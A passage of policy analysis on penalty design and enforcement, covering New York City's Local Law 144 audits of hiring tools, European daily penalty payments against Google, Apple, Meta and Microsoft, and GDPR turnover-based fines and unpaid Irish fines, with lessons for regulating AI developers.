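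They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. Under the statute, some would be breaches and others would not.

| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
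| It has had the audit done but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
| It sends candidates their notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since DLA Piper describes a duty to post the summary "clearly and conspicuously" |

The third reason matters most, and it follows from how DCWP defined the law's scope. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets the statute's "substantially assist or replace" test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way.

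Two banks could therefore rent the same ranking software and have different duties. If one bank gives the ranking 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a writing test 30% each, it needs an audit. If the other gives all three equal weight and never lets the ranking overrule the rest, it needs neither an audit nor a notice. Rejected applicants cannot see the weights, which may not exist in writing, and a bank that wants to avoid the law has a strong incentive to describe its process as the second bank does.

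Some employers seemed unsure whether the law applied to them. One posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other factor.

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any tool whose purpose is to score or rank job-seekers, however the employer claims to use it. They would also have employers file their audits in a standard format in one public collection. The broader definition would cover some tools that hardly influence anyone's career, and employers using them would pay for audits of little use. A drafter who wants to keep the narrower scope could instead require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of whether it considers itself covered, and why.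 A missing statement would still not prove a breach, since the firm might not use such software, but firms that do use it would have to put their reasoning on record, where an inspector could check it.

### When publishing costs more than the fine

An employer that knows the law applies may still prefer to publish nothing. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, but American discrimination law has a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's, investigators may presume that something is wrong and look further. The city's audits report this ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one gives evidence to rejected applicants and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law.

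Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $50,000 and its results are poor, and that publishing them adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million in damages and legal fees. The expected cost of complying is then $150,000. If the fines for a year without an audit total $136,875, the employer saves money by not complying even if the city is certain to catch it. If they total $546,500, the city would have to catch about 27% of such employers to make compliance cheaper. Without the lawsuit risk, it would have to catch only about 37% at the lower total and 9% at the higher one.

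The incentive is weakest for the employers that most need it, because the worse the results, the more publishing them hurts the employer. Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that employers withhold bad results. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer removed its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. Wright and colleagues asked the employer about this and got no answer. They accept that mismeasurement could also explain the good results, and that the employer may have stopped using the tool.

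Their claim that discrimination suits "can be much larger" than the fine is less certain than it sounds. They cite a 2023 settlement in which iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to the EEOC, which is well above $136,875 but below their own maximum for the fine. The software in that case automatically rejected older applicants, and the city's audits do not have to cover age. A class action over race or sex could cost far more, but so far the comparison is based mainly on lawyers' fears. Those fears may be enough to stop an employer from publishing its audit, especially when nobody seems to be imposing the fine.

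### What the State Comptroller found

The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit covered DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP relied on complaints and received hardly any. Mayuga had told the Council this six months before the audit and promised to continue with an "education-first approach".

One reason DCWP received so few complaints was that the city's 311 hotline often failed to pass them on. The Comptroller's staff called the hotline posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had not tried to find out why so few people complained.

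Even a perfect hotline would have had limited effect. To complain, an applicant has to know that software screened the application, suspect that the law covers the software, and care enough to report a missing document, even though having it would probably not have changed the outcome. By contrast, a delivery worker who has not been paid knows it at once and can say how much is owed.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which Timko and Schmidt say concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had made little use of its formal workbook for such reviews or its arrangement to consult the city's technology office.

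These 17 problems are possible breaches, and the published accounts do not say how many companies they involved. DCWP took the 32 names from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had posted audits. The city was therefore checking the firms that had made the most visible effort to comply. It had their documents, yet missed most of what another team of officials thought was wrong. The review could not show anything about firms that had posted no audit.

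Wright and colleagues had blamed the statute for this passivity, writing that it gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it. The Comptroller's view seems better supported, since the statute lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation and does not require them to wait for a complaint. However, it does not require employers to send DCWP their records regularly, a duty that would have made investigation much easier.

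### The city's reply and the tougher agency of 2026

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The second point is fair, but the first is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and cannot tell who is covered would see no such evidence even if non-compliance were common.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These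 refusals left the main weakness in place, because the department receives so few complaints that handling them better does little.

The agency's leadership changed within weeks, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that had charged job-seekers illegal fees, and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms. In September the city recovered a record $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

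All of these cases concerned fees or pay, and none involved Local Law 144, but there are signs that hiring software could be next. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research division, and had made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. It advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

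As of early December 2026, nearly three and a half years after enforcement began, the city does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144. DCWP's page on the law lists no penalties. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. Timko and Schmidt call enforcement actions "rare" rather than non-existent, so the city may have sent warnings or reached settlements without publicising them. But a penalty would have little effect on other employers if they never heard about it. Unlike the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study, New York's employers have had no public example to learn from.

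### How much of the failure was due to the size of the fine

The low fine was probably not the main reason Local Law 144 failed. Employers had almost no chance of paying it, so raising the top rate from $1,500 to $15,000 a day would have added almost nothing to the expected penalty. The low fine might have discouraged enforcement, because an understaffed agency has little reason to spend months proving that a tool is covered to collect $375 a day. But the agency could have counted each candidate who received no notice as a separate violation and sought millions of dollars from a large employer, and there is no public sign that it tried.

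Detection looks like the biggest failure, given the misrouted calls and missed problems, and the scope rule made it harder. Even with a perfect hotline, DCWP would have had to examine an employer's hiring process to establish that the law applied. Only 26 employers answered, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. That fits this explanation, but 26 is a small number, and some of the 23 may not have used such tools.

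The law gave applicants no private right of action, so only DCWP could seek these penalties. If applicants could have sued, their lawyers would have had a financial motive to look for breaches and, once a case was under way, the power to demand an employer's internal records. But they would have faced the same obstacle at the start, because an applicant needs some grounds for believing that the law covers the tool. Private suits might also have produced many claims over missing notices at companies whose tools were fair. With the scope rule unchanged, most suits would probably have targeted employers that had posted audit results or notices, because only they had admitted to using a tool.

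No one can measure how much each of these weaknesses contributed, because all four were present from the first day of enforcement and no similar city had the same law with a larger fine or a clearer scope. Nobody knows how many New York employers use tools that the law covers, so there is no compliance rate to track over time. Some employers stopped using the tools, which makes the record even harder to interpret because they post nothing, just like employers that hide their use.

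The change at DCWP may partly show whether the main problem is poor detection, the scope rule or the size of the fines. If the agency starts bringing cases while the fines and the scope rule stay the same, and a repeat of the Cornell search then finds many more audits, the main problem was probably poor detection. If the cases fail because employers can show that their tools fall outside the definition, it was probably the scope rule. If employers pay the fines and keep using unaudited tools, the fines are too small.

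## Daily fines: when a running penalty brings a firm into compliance

Under Local Law 144, New York City counts the days of breach after the fact. European regulators often instead order a firm to end a breach by a deadline and charge it a penalty for every day it is late.

A retrospective fine, which grows with the time a firm has already spent in breach, deters a firm only to the extent that it expects to be caught. But it is the only option when the breach ends before the authority acts. In 2013 Microsoft paid €561 million because an update to Windows 7 had left out a promised screen for choosing a web browser. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), the screen was missing from May 2011 until July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it.

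A forward-looking charge, which European law calls a periodic penalty payment, applies to a firm the authority has already caught breaking the law. That firm is almost certain to pay for each further day of breach, as long as the authority can see whether the breach continues. But a firm can break the law until the order arrives, comply before the deadline, and never pay the charge. Regulators can add an ordinary fine to penalize the earlier breach.

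### When delay pays

Suppose a firm earns b from each day of breach, and the daily charge is p. Delay is profitable whenever:

b > p

Postponing the repair adds a little to b because the firm keeps its money longer. On a $4 million repair at 10% annual interest, this is worth about $1,100 a day.

A daily fine high enough to make a firm comply can fail if the law caps the total. Suppose an AI developer makes $300,000 a day by selling a model without a required report. An uncapped fine of $500,000 a day would make it file at once. But if the law caps the total at $10 million, the fine stops growing after 20 days, and by the 34th day the developer has earned more than the cap. In three months, it would earn about $27 million and pay $10 million in fines.

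Regulators rarely know how much a firm gains each day by not complying. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, came closest to estimating this when it penalised Google over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) put France's contribution to the profits of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at €580 million to €640 million a year, or roughly €1.7 million a day. The CNIL threatened to charge Google €100,000 a day, about 6% of that daily profit. Paying the charge would have been cheaper than complying if making cookies easy to refuse cost Google more than 6% of its French profit.

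That is plausible. The CNIL cited figures showing that consent on computers fell from 70% to 55% once websites had to ask for it explicitly. Google complied anyway, but not all of its profit depends on cookies, so its loss may have been much smaller than that drop suggests.

### Cookie buttons in France

Visitors to Google's French sites needed one click to accept cookies and five to refuse them. On Facebook, refusing took three clicks, according to DLA Piper (2022). On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million, and gave each company three months to make refusing as easy as accepting. The daily penalty for missing that deadline was the highest French law allowed, but it was only about 0.02% of daily revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, and about 0.035% at Meta, Facebook's parent, which took in roughly $118 billion in 2021.

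Facebook added a button labelled "only allow essential cookies" within the deadline, according to the consultancy Aphaia. Google's product manager Adhya (2022) announced equal "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons in *New cookie choices in Europe*. These had begun to appear on YouTube in France that April, at about the time the three-month deadline expired. The CNIL closed the Facebook order in July 2022 and the Google order a year later. Neither company appears to have paid any daily fines.

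Smaller daily penalties had similar results. The CNIL threatened Microsoft with €60,000 a day over its search engine Bing and closed the order in under five months (CNIL, *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED*, 2023). It threatened the games publisher Voodoo with €20,000 a day and closed that order in under seven months (CNIL, *Mobile games*, 2023). The CNIL chose to announce these closures, so the cases may make daily penalties look more effective than they are.

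The daily charge probably worked mainly as a deadline. A company that ignored it also risked a new fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would have been more than $3.6 billion. The required change was also unusually clear. In February 2021 the CNIL had written to Google, saying it should put an "I refuse" button next to "I accept". Hundreds of thousands of other websites had already made a similar change, and anyone with a browser could check whether Google had.

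Google's compliance was narrow, however. An earlier order, from December 2020, had required it to explain cookies better or pay the same €100,000 a day. Google met that deadline but left cookies hard to refuse, which led to the second order, covering the banners on google.fr and YouTube. According to CNIL (2025), people creating a Google account still faced a choice biased towards targeted advertising until October 2023. CNIL fined Google another €325 million for its account cookies and for advertisements placed among Gmail messages, and again threatened €100,000 a day if it did not comply within six months. Alphabet's revenue had almost doubled since 2020, so the same daily fine now equalled about 0.01% of a day's revenue.

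### Apple and the €50 million cap

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) relied on a periodic penalty alone when it ordered Apple, in August 2021, to change its terms for dating apps. Apple had to let the apps use other payment systems and direct customers to ways of paying outside the app. If it didn't, ACM would charge it €5 million a week, up to €50 million. Apple's worldwide revenue was then about $1 billion a day, so the weekly charge was about 0.08% of a week's revenue.

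After a court challenge, the deadline fell on 15 January 2022. Apple reported that it had complied, according to ACM's *Apple has adjusted its policy for dating apps*. Nine days later ACM announced that Apple had not complied. Apple let dating apps only register an "interest" in using another payment system, and made them choose between two options when they were entitled to both. In February ACM also rejected Apple's condition that providers develop an entirely new app. Apple reached the penalty cap in late March, and ACM confirmed its compliance in June, about five months after the deadline.

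Apple's revenue from Dutch dating apps can hardly explain this resistance. At a 30% commission, Apple would have earned €5 million a week only if the apps took nearly €17 million a week from Dutch iPhone users, or about €870 million a year in a country of under 18 million people. Apple more likely feared that a concession on dating apps would spread to other apps and countries. If so, b is the value of the practice everywhere, while the charge reflects a breach in one small market.

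It is less clear that Apple treated the €50 million as the price of continuing as before. It made a better offer the same weekend the tenth payment fell due, which it would have had no reason to do if it had paid for the right to continue. But ACM could issue a further order with higher penalties, so €50 million was not necessarily the final price. More than two months also passed between the last payment and ACM's acceptance of Apple's terms, although ACM spent part of that time consulting app providers and independent experts.

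An appeal can pause a running penalty, as the dispute over Apple's commission shows. A judge suspended the part of the order covering it in December 2021. According to ACM, the District Court of Rotterdam lifted the suspension in June 2025 and ruled that Apple would not get its €50 million back. In March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement again, until six weeks after the final appeal, because the European Commission was negotiating with Apple over the same fees. By then, more than four and a half years after the order, the penalty had not changed the commission.

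Apple announced new EU-wide fees in August 2026, including a standard 26% commission on in-app purchases (Stanciuc, 2026, *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*). The announcement followed a separate €500 million fine from the Commission. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) noted that Apple's earlier concessions to the EU had each come with new terms that helped it keep its market position. A regulator that objects to one condition can easily find that the firm has replaced it with another.

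### Norway, Microsoft and the value of fighting on

In 2023 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from using people's online behaviour to target advertisements at them. Meta missed the 4 August deadline, and on 14 August the authority began fining it 1 million kroner (about $98,000) a day, according to Brussels Signal (2023). The fine was about 0.03% of Meta's daily revenue. It could run only until 3 November, so Meta could owe at most 82 million kroner (about $8 million).

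Meta had promised to ask European users for consent, but Macaulay (2023) reported in *Norway fines Meta 1 MILLION crowns per day over data harvesting* that this did not satisfy the regulator. In November Meta began offering users in Europe a choice between accepting the advertising and paying for a subscription. The Norwegian fine probably contributed little to this change. Datatilsynet had asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to make the measures final, and the board adopted its decision on 27 October (EDPB's *Décision contraignante d’urgence 01/2023* (2023)). The New Daily (2023) had pointed out in August that a referral could extend the ban to the rest of Europe. Losing that market would have cost Meta far more than the fine of $98,000 a day.

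An Oslo court refused to block the daily fine in 2023, but Norway's Privacy Board overturned it in June 2024. The Board decided that Datatilsynet had no power to impose daily fines on international companies in cross-border cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines*. The advertising ban remained in force.

Microsoft faced a much larger daily fine and held out much longer. In March 2004 the European Commission fined it €497 million for abusing its dominant position and gave it 120 days to supply the information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows (*Microsoft's European Union Court Battle*, 2009). The documentation had to be "complete and accurate". In July 2006 the Commission decided that it still was not, and imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of the 187 days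 from mid-December 2005. IP-Watch (2006) called this the first such payment in the EU's history.

The dispute then moved from the documents to their price. In February 2008 the Commission imposed another €899 million because Microsoft had charged rivals unreasonable amounts for access until 22 October 2007, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2008). Silicon Republic reported that the penalty covered June 2006 to October 2007, which works out at about €1.8 million a day. DW gave Microsoft's 2006 revenue as €29.7 billion, or €81 million a day, so the two charges took roughly 2% of its revenue while they ran. An EU court later cut the second penalty to €860 million (*Microsoft's €899M non-compliance penalty, cut to €860M*).

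Microsoft lost its appeal against the original decision in September 2007 and complied the following month, after 21 months of daily fines. The timing suggests that it had been paying partly to preserve its chance of winning in court.

### Why some firms complied sooner

| Case | Charge | Share of daily worldwide revenue | Delay after the deadline | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
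| Google, France | €100,000 a day | 0.02% | Little or none | Added a "Reject all" button |
| Facebook, France | €100,000 a day | 0.035% | None | Added a button to refuse optional cookies |
| Apple, Netherlands | €5m a week, up to €50m | 0.08% | About 5 months | Allowed other ways to pay in dating apps |
| Meta, Norway | 1m kroner a day for up to 82 days | 0.03% | About 3 months | Asked users to accept the advertising or pay |
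| Microsoft, EU | €1.5m, later about €1.8m, a day | About 2% | Over 3 years, including 22 months in the charging period | Completed its documentation and cut its prices |

The charge's share of revenue does not explain the pattern, since the company that faced the highest rate took the longest. Five cases are too few to show why, particularly since every company was also under some other pressure. But in the French cases, anyone could see the breach, and each company could fix it in a few months. Microsoft had to meet standards of completeness and reasonable pricing, which its engineers and lawyers could dispute with the Commission's for years. Apple's case falls in between, because the authority could quickly see whether a dating app had another way to take payment but needed months to judge whether the terms attached to it were fair.

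Meta and Apple also had more at stake, because they were defending much of their business model, whereas a refuse button cost Google and Facebook some advertising income.

### Setting the terms of a charge

A periodic penalty has to start late enough to give the firm time for a proper repair. Google told the CNIL that it needed at least six months to change its banners. The CNIL gave it three, and Google started the rollout roughly on time. Firms have an incentive to exaggerate how long they need, so an authority should probably ask for a work plan before it accepts their estimate.

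The daily rate should exceed what the firm gains from a day of breach, including the value of the precedent. If the authority cannot estimate this gain, it can set the fine as a percentage of turnover, which at least rises as the firm grows. EU competition law allows up to 5% of average daily turnover, whereas France's fixed daily limit of €100,000 deters larger companies less. A cap on the total protects a firm from ruin over an honest dispute, but the firm could choose to pay that total and stay in breach. To prevent this, the law can let the authority issue a second order at a higher rate as soon as the first cap is reached.

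The drafter must also decide who certifies that the breach has ended, and whether the charge runs while they check. The CNIL required Google to send proof of compliance, so the regulator did not have to prove non-compliance. If the charge runs during the check, the firm pays more when the authority is slow, but if it stops as soon as the firm files something, the firm may file anything. A workable compromise is to pause the charge on filing and apply it retroactively if the filing is inadequate. The certificate should cover only what the authority checked. GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED* noted that closing the Google order did not mean that the new cookie windows complied with French law as a whole.

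The law also needs to specify whether an appeal stops the daily fine. In France an appeal does not suspend the order, and its highest administrative court refused Google's request to suspend the 2020 order. This keeps pressure on the firm to comply, but the firm may spend money on changes that a court later finds were not required. If an appeal does stop the fine, well-funded firms will appeal. The law could instead let the fine accumulate during the appeal and require the firm to deposit the money, with interest going to whichever side wins.

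### Which AI duties suit a running charge

A daily fine works very well when a required document is missing. If an AI developer has not published its safety framework, anyone can see that it is absent. The developer can fix the breach by publishing it, and the fine stops on the day it does so. Illinois, for example, charges $1,000 a day for an unfiled ownership statement. Late answers to a regulator's request for records and refusals to let an auditor in work the same way.

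Concealed incidents are different, because the authority cannot order a developer to report something that nobody outside the firm knows about. If a retrospective fine counted the days of silence, a developer that had hidden an incident for 100 days would face 100 days of fines for admitting it, and might prefer to stay silent.

Daily fines are not suited to shallow assessments, because nobody can say on which day an assessment became adequate. The authority would have to choose the date afterward, as the Commission did with Microsoft's prices, and an AI safety assessment is even harder to measure than a price.

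Daily charges also give a firm a reason to rush. Suppose an authority tells the invented developer that its tests for dangerous capabilities are inadequate, and allows 30 days to repeat them before charging $500,000 a day. A cosmetic repeat takes 30 days and costs $0.2 million. A thorough one takes 120 days, so the developer would pay $45 million in charges, raising the total cost from $4 million to $49 million. With a 5% chance of catching cosmetic work, the fine for it would have to rise from $76 million to $976 million to make thorough testing the cheaper choice. A higher daily rate, such as the $1 million in one US Senate bill, would make the problem worse.

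An authority can still use daily fines to get an assessment started. It could set separate deadlines for hiring an evaluator, giving that evaluator access to the model, agreeing on a test plan and handing over the results, and fine the developer for each day it is late. The plan would determine how long the testing takes, and the developer would owe no daily fine while it kept to the plan. If the tests then proved too weak to find a serious problem, the authority could impose a one-off fine that did not depend on how long the tests took.

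## Revenue-scaled fines: what the GDPR record shows

A one-off fine deters only if it is large enough to matter to the firm that pays it. France's daily charge of €100,000 was tiny relative to Google's revenue but would have ruined a small website. European lawmakers addressed this problem in the GDPR by letting the maximum fine rise with turnover. The record since then shows how close fines come to the maximum and how much money authorities collect, but it provides less evidence of how firms have changed their behavior.

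### Which breaches, and whose turnover

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two tiers of fines. The upper tier, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, covers breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights over their data and of the rules on transfers abroad. The lower tier, with a maximum of €10 million or 2%, covers most organisational duties, such as keeping data secure and reporting leaks to the authority. It also covers the GDPR duty closest to a safety assessment, the data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis that a firm must complete before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk.

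The percentage applies to the turnover of the "undertaking", a term from EU competition law for an economic unit that may contain many companies. If a parent company controls the subsidiary that broke the rules, the maximum fine depends on the whole group's turnover. Without this rule, a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its riskiest product in a subsidiary with little turnover.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the turnover of a company's corporate group determines the maximum GDPR fine. The case concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000), based on the turnover of the group that owned ILVA. The trial court looked only at ILVA and fined it 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that a court should also consider the group's real economic strength when it chooses the fine.

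### From the ceiling to a fine

Authorities in different countries used to set very different fines for alleged breaches. According to The National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board responded in May 2022 by proposing a five-step method for calculating fines. The Board adopted a final version a year later.

A hypothetical retail group with a turnover of €2 billion starts using software to score its customers. It skips the impact assessment but otherwise uses the data lawfully.

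| Step | What the authority decides | Running figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the conduct | One system and one breach, so one ceiling applies | None yet |
| 2. Choose a starting amount | Medium seriousness, at 15% of the €40m ceiling | €6m |
| 3. Adjust for the firm's behaviour | The group ignored its own data protection officer, so add 30% | €7.8m |
| 4. Check the legal maximum | The figure is below €40m | €7.8m |
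| 5. Check that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive | The group gained €9m by launching early, so raise the fine | €12m |

The board's guidelines set the starting amount at up to 10% of the ceiling for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. They leave later adjustments to the authority. The board insists that setting a fine is not a mathematical exercise, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss noted in *Calculation of fines under the GDPR*.

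In this example, the authority compares the fine with the group's gain only in the last step. A €12 million fine would make a €9 million gain unprofitable in expectation only if the chance of being fined was above 75%. If the chance was 25%, the fine would have to exceed €36 million, nearly the whole ceiling.

The guidelines let authorities greatly reduce the starting amount of a fine for small firms. A company with a turnover of €40 million faces a fixed ceiling of €10 million, a quarter of its turnover. A starting amount of 15% of that ceiling would be €1.5 million, but authorities can reduce it to between 1.5% and 10% of that figure for a firm of this size, or €22,500 to €150,000. The reduced amount is at most about 0.4% of the company's turnover, close to the retail group's 0.3% at the same step. Authorities that follow the guidelines will therefore rarely fine small firms close to the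 fixed ceiling.

For the hypothetical AI developer with revenue of $600 million, a fine at 15% of the 2% ceiling would be $1.8 million. Making real assessment the developer's cheapest choice would take a fine of $76 million, but even the full upper-tier ceiling would be $24 million.

### Where a percentage falls short

A fine set as a percentage of turnover rises as a firm grows, without any action by the legislature. But because it is based on turnover, it does not track the profit from a breach. Suppose a supermarket chain and an advertising company each have an annual turnover of €10 billion, with profit margins of 2% and 30%. A 4% fine costs each of them €400 million, which is two years' profit for the supermarket chain and about seven weeks' profit for the advertising company.

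The ceiling is also based on one year's turnover, however long the breach lasts. If the advertising company makes an extra €500 million a year from using data unlawfully, and the authority takes three years to stop it, the company gains €1.5 billion and can be fined at most €400 million. The authority can consider that gain when setting the fine, but it cannot exceed the ceiling.

Harm can also be out of proportion to turnover. A start-up with no sales could leak the medical records of millions of people, and its fine would still be capped at €20 million. Sometimes the mismatch hurts the firm. When Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, the company objected that the fine was almost 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

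### Eight years of fines

Two law firms give different totals for GDPR fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) put the total at €7.1 billion up to January 2026, including fines in Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counted 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to March. Most of the gap is probably due to a €746 million fine on Amazon, which a court annulled after DLA Piper had published its survey. Both counts omit fines that authorities kept confidential.

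Hardly any fines are close to CMS's average of €2.28 million. In 2025 Ireland imposed four fines totalling nearly €531 million, while Slovakia imposed 542 totalling €468,953, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The average Slovak fine was therefore about €865. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* calculated that Ireland and France accounted for 89% of the year's fines by value, and that one fine on TikTok made up 46%.

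Ireland matters so much because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main EU establishment. The fines listed on the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page totaled €4.04 billion in April 2026. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn accounted for all but about €4 million of that. Meta's companies accounted for €2.85 billion, or 40% of DLA Piper's total for all of Europe.

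| Company | Fine | Decision | Approximate share of the group's turnover | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2bn | May 2023 | 1.1% | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Amazon | €746m | July 2021 | 0.2% | Annulled in March 2026; new decision in preparation |
| TikTok | €530m | April 2025 | 0.4% | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Google | €403m | September 2026 | 0.1% | Six months to change its practices |

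All of these breaches fell at least partly in the upper tier, where fines can reach 4% of revenue. Even the record fine on Meta was only about a quarter of that maximum, and Amazon's was about a twentieth. If a large company is fined under a law with a 4% cap, the fine will probably be between 0.1% and 1% of its revenue.

The Google case also shows how long the process takes. Consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018. Ireland opened an inquiry in early 2020 that lasted more than six years, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). After the fine, Google had six months to comply, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*. The fine came almost eight years after the complaint, and an appeal could add several more.

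### Fines that nobody has paid

By April 2026, Ireland had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of its €4.04 billion in GDPR fines. Meta paid €17 million of that for a set of data breaches. Every other fine above €1 million was under appeal, including one imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021.

The delay comes from Irish law, which does not make a fine payable until a court has confirmed it. If the company appeals, the regulator must wait for the result. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that the state had collected €815,000 of the €1.55 billion in fines from one year. Several appeals were on hold until the EU's top court ruled on a case brought by WhatsApp, according to Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid*.

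These companies may eventually pay in full, so the 0.5% is not the probability that a company will have to pay its fine. But delay reduces what a fine costs a company, even if it loses every appeal. If no interest accrues and the company can earn 8% a year on its money, a fine paid ten years after the breach costs it only 46% of the stated amount. The managers responsible for the breach may also have left by then.

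Requiring a court's approval protects firms from an authority's mistakes. In 2020, for example, a court in Bonn cut a fine on the German telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. The company had been fined because callers could get a customer's details by giving a name and date of birth. The court considered the breach minor and thought the authorities' formula gave too much weight to turnover.

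A law can protect firms in this way without letting them keep the money for years. When OpenAI challenged its Italian fine, the court suspended payment only on the condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. If Irish law had required the same, Meta would have needed nearly €3 billion in guarantees for its appeals and would have had less to gain from prolonging them.

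### Amazon and OpenAI in court

Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon over its use of people's online behaviour to target advertising. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it on 12 March 2026. The higher court still agreed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis and had not informed people properly, according to the authority's account of the judgment (CNPD, 2026).

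The fine was annulled because of a later change in the case law. In 2023, in a case about the landlord Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a firm only if the firm broke the GDPR intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's authority had not examined intent or negligence in 2021. Paperjam reported that the authority must also consider which of the GDPR's other measures might have been more suitable. In August 2026 the authority's president, Tine Larsen, said that it was working on a new decision with the other European authorities, but that it was too early to discuss the timing or outcome (RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026)).

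Amazon had changed the practice before the court's final hearing in January 2026, so the authority got the change it wanted without collecting any money. The change is hard to credit to the fine, because the authority had also ordered Amazon to comply. Since March 2024, a separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has also required Amazon to get consent before combining people's data across its services.

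The OpenAI case ended without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, accused the company of training ChatGPT's models without first identifying a legal basis, failing to report a data breach, informing users poorly and not checking their ages. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

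The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court rejected this argument in March 2026, holding that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary gained that status, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). PPC Land reported that the court annulled the whole decision on this ground and never examined OpenAI's compliance.

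The ruling sensibly keeps a company with one responsible regulator from facing 27 separate cases, but it also allows a company to change regulators during an investigation. A drafter could prevent this by fixing the responsible authority on the day a case opens.

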